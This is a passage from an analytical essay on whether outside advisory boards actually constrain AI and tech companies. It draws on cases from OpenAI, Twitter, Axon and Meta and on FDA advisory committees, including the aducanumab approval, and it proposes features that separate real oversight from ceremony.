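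Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Toner left, replied in The Economist. They described ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also cited a law firm's review, which rejected the idea that safety concerns had made it necessary to replace Altman. The review bears on whether the directors were right to dismiss him a year after the launch, not on whether he had told them about it.

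The argument that ChatGPT was only a new way to use an existing model is stronger. If so, management could reasonably have treated it as a minor release that did not need the directors' attention. Nobody at OpenAI expected it to become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. Still, the case shows that a company can badly misjudge which of its decisions are major.

OpenAI's directors had more power than advisers because they could dismiss the chief executive. They could not use that power over the ChatGPT launch because they did not know about it beforehand. Toner gave the launch as one example of the poor communication that led them to dismiss the chief executive, but the staff's threat to leave forced them to reverse the dismissal within days.

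### The end of Twitter's council

Twitter created its Trust and Safety Council in 2016. By 2022 it included about 100 independent organisations, which advised the company on problems such as hate speech, child exploitation and suicide. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and promised a new content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints". He said the company would not make major content decisions or reinstate accounts until the new council met.

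Three weeks later Musk restored Donald Trump's account after a Twitter poll in which about 15 million accounts voted, 51.8% of them in favour. The promised council had not met. Musk blamed activist groups, saying they had broken an agreement not to discourage advertisers. Leaders of those groups denied making any such agreement.

On 8 December three members of the old council resigned, saying that users' safety was getting worse. Four days later Twitter dissolved the council by email, shortly before the remaining members were due to meet company representatives online. The company said it was reconsidering how to get outside views and that the council was not the best structure for this. It also said its safety work would move faster.

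Twitter abolished the old council without having a new one ready, so nobody held the role for the time being. A new owner may well want different advisers, though, and a council of 100 organisations is an unwieldy way to get advice on urgent questions.

### Which pressures reversed a decision

Advice alone worked once in these cases, when Axon kept facial recognition off its cameras in 2019. Axon had not promised the product to anyone, and the technology was so poor that the company lost little by waiting. Advice failed when Smith announced the school drones, although board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. It also failed in January against the erotic mode, which Altman had promised in public three months earlier. An executive looks weak if he withdraws a public promise because a board objects, which is a practical reason to consult the board before an announcement and not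 just before a launch.

After the announcements, the companies changed course only under pressure from people they needed. Axon sells to public agencies that answer to voters, and its reputation with those customers was threatened when nine respected experts resigned together and explained why in detail publicly. OpenAI faced pressure from its investors and engineers. The size of the board majority seems to have mattered much less, since a unanimous warning in January failed to stop OpenAI, just as an 8–4 vote had failed to restrain Axon.

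Resignations do not always give a board leverage either. Three members left Twitter's council, and the company abolished it within the week. Musk had just taken Twitter private, so he had no public shareholders to reassure, and he had shown little interest in the council's approval. Many advertisers stopped spending, which hurt the company far more than the resignations, but Twitter did not bring the council back.

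Timing limited what all these pressures could achieve. Axon and OpenAI could retreat easily because neither disputed product was finished and in use. By the time anyone could object to the Indian test or the launch of ChatGPT, people were already using the models. Both retreats were also provisional. Axon said it was "pausing" its drone, OpenAI put its erotic mode "on hold", and neither promised to resume only if its advisers agreed.

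## Telling oversight from ceremony

A consultation is a ceremony if no response could have changed the decision. Suppose the developer in the medication example has told investors that its chatbot will stop discussing doses, and its executives have privately agreed not to reverse that decision. They then brief the user council, wait six weeks, read its report and publish a courteous reply. From outside this looks like a good consultation, even though the council could not have changed the decision.

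Ceremonial consultation is hard to detect because it depends on what the company would have done if the council had answered differently. Outsiders can't tell from how often the company follows advice. If it accepts nine recommendations out of ten, the council may have persuaded it, guessed what it already planned to do, or received only questions with convenient answers. Overruling the council doesn't prove that the consultation was ceremonial, since managers can listen with an open mind and remain unconvinced. Outsiders therefore have to look at the conditions under which the company consulted the council.

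### Participation as public relations

The complaint that officials consult people for show is much older than AI. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they gave residents. She drew on American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, one of which she had advised. On the lowest rung she put advisory committees whose members officials "educated" until they supported the plan. Informing people, consulting them and letting them advise ranked higher, but she called all three tokenism. She used the term "citizen power" only from the sixth rung up, where residents could negotiate.

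Arnstein pointed out that consultation alone gives people no assurance that officials will take their concerns into account. By that standard, most user councils and advisory boards are token bodies. Such a council may still influence a decision, because it may know something that changes a manager's mind.

Arnstein's examples help identify when consultation is only ceremony. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the mothers had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. Haringey put its residents in a similar position by leaving the alternatives out of its questionnaire.

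Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers against "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, such as users' clicks that improve a model, from short consultations and lasting partnerships. In lasting partnerships, communities help decide whether a developer should build a model at all, as *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarises the idea. An A/B test is at most participation as work, and *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that people cannot participate without knowing it.

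Sloane and colleagues note that as cities begin to require workshops before approving building projects, the workshops can become performances in which experts ignore what people tell them. This is a concern for any legal duty to consult, which may lead developers to hold meetings without giving them a reason to listen.

### Formal and real authority

Even a board with the right to decide may have little influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal, such as a board of directors, has the right to choose a project, and an agent, such as a manager, investigates the options and recommends one. If the principal has learned nothing herself, she will approve the recommendation as long as their interests overlap enough, because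 at least one project would be very bad for her and she could pick it by choosing blindly. The agent then has real authority even though the principal keeps the right to decide.

A simplified version of the model applies to the ten-member advisory board in the medication example. Suppose the board reviews 100 changes to health answers, and the product team's proposal is the best option for patients in 70 of them. The share of decisions that the board can improve is then:

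share improved = E × (1 − α)

E is the chance that the board finds out for itself which option is best, and α is the chance that the team has already proposed it. If the board sees only the team's slides, E might be 10%, because now and then a member has treated similar patients, and the board would catch 3 of the 30 bad proposals. If it has the raw test results and a pharmacist to check them, E might rise to 60%, and it would catch 18. A veto would force the company to act on the board's objections, but it would not help the board find more bad proposals.

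Advisers gain real authority when they know something the company does not. The outside experts on AlphaFold had no power over DeepMind, but they knew why biologists would want the low-confidence predictions, and DeepMind kept those predictions. It also helps if the company can verify what its advisers tell it. A veto can make a board less informed. Aghion and Tirole find that when two parties' interests differ sharply, the agent may share less with a principal who has formal authority, for fear that she will use the information against him. A board with a veto therefore needs its own right to documents.

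### Does advice without power matter? The FDA's committees

Corporate advisory boards have left too few records to tell oversight from ceremony, but the FDA, the American drug regulator, has left hundreds. Before it approves a drug or acts on a safety problem, the FDA can convene a committee of outside experts, including some patient and industry representatives. The committee usually votes, but the agency can disregard the result. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes with what the FDA had done by November 2022. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* gives later figures from the investment bank Jefferies.

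| Period | Source | How often the FDA departed from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2006 | Earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues | 28% (new drugs only) |
| 2008–2015 | Earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues | 22% |
| 2010–2021 | Daval and colleagues | 12% (36 of 298) |
| 2020–2024 | Jefferies, in BioSpace | 16% |
| 2025 | Jefferies, in BioSpace | 43% (3 of 7) |

The studies used different methods, so the table does not show a reliable trend. One different decision in 2025 would have cut the last figure to 29%.

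The FDA approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that its advisers supported and 20 of the 60 that they opposed. The agency could have agreed with its advisers this often without being influenced by them, because poor trial results would lead to both a negative vote and a refusal. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high level of agreement, which their data cannot distinguish: the advisers often convince the agency, they predict its decision, or the agency arranges the meeting to favour the result it wants.

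The 20 approvals are not all cases of overruling either. Only 8 drugs were approved within a year of a negative vote. The median wait for those eventually approved was 700 days, compared with 74 after a positive vote, so new evidence may have emerged in between. The FDA rarely took new evidence back to the committee. The advisers voted in favour all six times it held a second vote on a rejected drug, though these may have been the drugs whose evidence had improved most. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* takes the pattern to mean that the agency uses its committees for public legitimacy and avoids recalling them before a controversial reversal. That is possible, but meetings are also expensive, and the voting record does not show the agency's motives.

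The FDA's approval of aducanumab in 2021 is better evidence that an agency can consult its advisers without asking them the decisive question. The drug, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped its two large trials in March 2019 because they seemed unlikely to succeed, but later analysis suggested that the drug had slowed patients' decline in one of them. On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether that trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain.

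On 7 June 2021 the FDA instead granted the drug accelerated approval, which allows the agency to rely on a marker of disease, in this case the plaques, if an effect on the marker is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA had not asked its advisory committee about this route. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report for the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, found that the FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months. The agency changed course only after a council of its own experts responded unfavourably, and then reviewed the drug on the new basis for just three weeks. The advisory committee had also worked from a briefing document that the FDA wrote jointly with Biogen. An internal FDA review later judged this inappropriate, given how much the agency's offices disagreed about the drug.

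The FDA therefore did not contradict the committee's answer, but it never asked the committee the question that decided the matter. There were some good arguments for its decision. Patients had waited since 2003 for a new Alzheimer's drug, and in September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that another drug that reduces amyloid had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. The committee might have found the argument about plaques persuasive if it had heard it.

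### What public votes and published reasons add

The law generally requires the FDA's advisory committees to meet in public, and members usually explain their votes after casting them, according to *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*. Doctors and insurers therefore knew that none of the 11 advisers had backed aducanumab, which the FDA approved. Three members resigned, and some said the process had "made a mockery" of the committee's role, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*. If the advice had been secret, the matter might have ended with the approval.

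Several large medical centres and insurers declined to offer or cover aducanumab. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had estimated that sales could reach $18 billion a year, but it earned $3 million from the drug in 2021. It discontinued the drug in January 2024. *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that the company cited other priorities and denied any concern about safety or effectiveness. The vote gave hospitals and insurers an independent judgment to compare with the FDA's, but nobody can say how much it contributed to their decisions, because they could also study the trial results themselves.

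When the reasons for a decision are published, critics can compare the question advisers answered with the one that settled the decision. On the day of the approval, Dunn (2021) explained the FDA's reasoning to the committee's chair in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* and acknowledged that the meeting had not directly discussed accelerated approval. Cavazzoni told the public the same in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*. By contrast, the public learned of the OpenAI council's warning about the erotic mode from a newspaper. A developer's large business customers could act as a check, as hospitals did with aducanumab, but only if they could read the advice.

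Advisers' reasons matter too, because a yes-or-no vote leaves a lot out. In April 2026 a committee voted 6 to 3 against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant. McKenzie, in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, quotes a former FDA official who thought a "more conceptual discussion" of the unusual trial design would have been more useful.

### Seven features to check

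Outsiders can check for features that give advice a chance of changing a decision. But they cannot know what executives are thinking, and a company can imitate each of these features.

| Feature | Question for an outsider | How a company can comply in form only |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic triggers | Which decisions must go to the body, whether or not the company wants its advice? | List minor decisions, or define major ones so narrowly that none qualifies |
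| Early timing | Did the body see the proposal before the company announced or promised it? | Consult early, but only about the details |
| Access to information | Can the body question staff and get documents that the company did not offer? | Deliver thousands of pages just before the meeting |
| Independent appointment and funding | Who can end a member's term or cut the budget? | Let a selection panel choose the members, and choose the panel |
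| Published advice | Can the public read the advice, the vote and any dissent? | Publish a summary by its own staff |
| Reasoned reply | Did the company explain, before acting, why it rejected each main recommendation? | Say that it carefully considered all views |
| Remedy | Who can suspend or reverse a decision if the company skips the consultation? | Accept a penalty smaller than the gain from skipping it |

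Adding the answers into a score would be misleading, because one gap can make the other features useless. The FDA's committee published its advice and received a reasoned reply, but the agency could choose what to ask because nothing triggered consultation automatically. The test also works better on a single decision than on a body as a whole, since a company may consult properly about a warning label but not at all about a launch.

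A developer that wanted to prove its openness could give an auditor a dated copy of its plan before each consultation, and the auditor could later publish how the final decision differed. This would make it easier to tell a board that changed the plan from one that merely predicted it. A developer might still deposit a harsher plan than it wanted, then give up the parts it never meant to keep. That would be riskier if the auditor could also read the developer's earlier emails, which could expose the tactic, just as internal documents exposed the British government's motives in the benefits case.

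### Four bodies compared

In the table below, "unknown" is not a mark against a company, because a charter or contract may contain the answer.

| Feature | Axon's former board | OpenAI's Expert Council | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic triggers | Yes, according to its chair; exact list unknown | Unknown | Users can appeal about posts; none for policy changes | Notice of certain actions; no known duty to consult on releases |
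| Early timing | Yes for the narrow drone pilot, no for the school drones | After the erotic mode's announcement, before its launch | After Meta acts on posts; before the wider rollout of Community Notes | Unknown for releases |
| Access to information | Unknown | Briefings; other rights unknown | Unknown | Can request information; Anthropic may refuse some |
| Independent appointment and funding | Unknown | OpenAI set it up; terms and pay unknown | Protected terms and a trust fund, but Meta decides on new money | Trustees elect their successors; shareholders can change the trust |
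| Published advice | Yes | Not on the erotic mode | Yes | Very little |
| Reasoned reply | Duty unknown | Duty unknown | Yes, Meta must respond publicly | None known |
| Remedy | None known, apart from resigning | None known | Binding rulings on posts; none on policy | Can replace three directors, and a seventh with a committee's consent |

Meta's board has the most complete set of features, but several of them cover only individual posts. The board publishes reasons for its decisions, which Yoshino and Lemos value because published decisions set precedents and allow criticism. Anthropic's trust has the strongest remedy of the four but publishes almost nothing.

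The trust's real authority also depends on what its trustees can find out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If so, the trustees would depend on the company's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is, and could end up approving whatever the staff recommend. They could reduce that risk by using their right to information and hiring their own experts. The directors they elect may know more. Reuters reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

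Axon's old board had no known remedy if the company ignored it, yet it kept facial recognition off the company's cameras for years. A body that fails part of the test can still change a decision when the company is willing to give way. The features it lacks matter most when the company badly wants to go ahead, as Axon did after Uvalde.

### Delay, capture and the risk of having no board

George Tidmarsh, then the head of the FDA's drug centre, argued in September 2025 that committee meetings on individual drugs were redundant and took "a tremendous amount of work". AI developers release products much faster than drug companies, so they could make the same complaint more strongly. But regulators can sometimes seek advice even on urgent decisions. During the pandemic, the FDA consulted a committee about the emergency authorisation of molnupiravir, a Covid-19 drug, though it did not reconvene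 its vaccine advisers before authorising a third Pfizer dose for the general population.

A company's plea of urgency also warrants caution, because in Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with less time to investigate a proposal loses real authority to the person who wrote it. This is another reason for emergency measures to lapse unless the developer consults on them.

A company can also gain influence over a strong board that is supposed to check it, for example through appointments. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, explain that temporary members with relevant expertise join the FDA's permanent advisers for particular meetings and vote alongside them. The temporary members bring knowledge that the permanent advisers lack, but whoever picks them could also influence the outcome.

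Banning one kind of conflict of interest does not ensure that a panel is balanced. In April 2025 the FDA restricted drug company employees from serving on its committees. That summer it held two expert panels in a new format, and critics called them one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research non-profit, told BioSpace that the organisers did not seem to want "any real difference of opinion".

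An AI developer's advisory board would face the same tension between independence and knowledge. Besides giving members long single terms, it could publish dissents and replace a few members each year, so that some are always new.

Companies may also respond to demanding standards by creating no board at all, but the FDA's record suggests that keeping a board weak does not protect it from neglect. The agency's advisory committees have never been able to bind it, yet their meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021 and seven in 2025. After July 2025, no committee met about a drug for nine months. Meetings have since resumed. In the summer of 2026, according to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust*, advisers voted 9 to 3 against a cell therapy for a muscle disease and, the next day, 10 to 3 for a melanoma treatment. The agency still decides when to convene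 its committees.

A developer can easily abandon a voluntary board, so the reliable safeguard is a statute, or a contract that the developer cannot end alone. Where neither exists, a weak board is usually better than none if it can publish its advice, because customers, employees and investors can then use that advice. A board that sees only what the developer shows it and must keep its advice secret may be worse than none, because the developer can still cite the board as proof that it listened to all sides.
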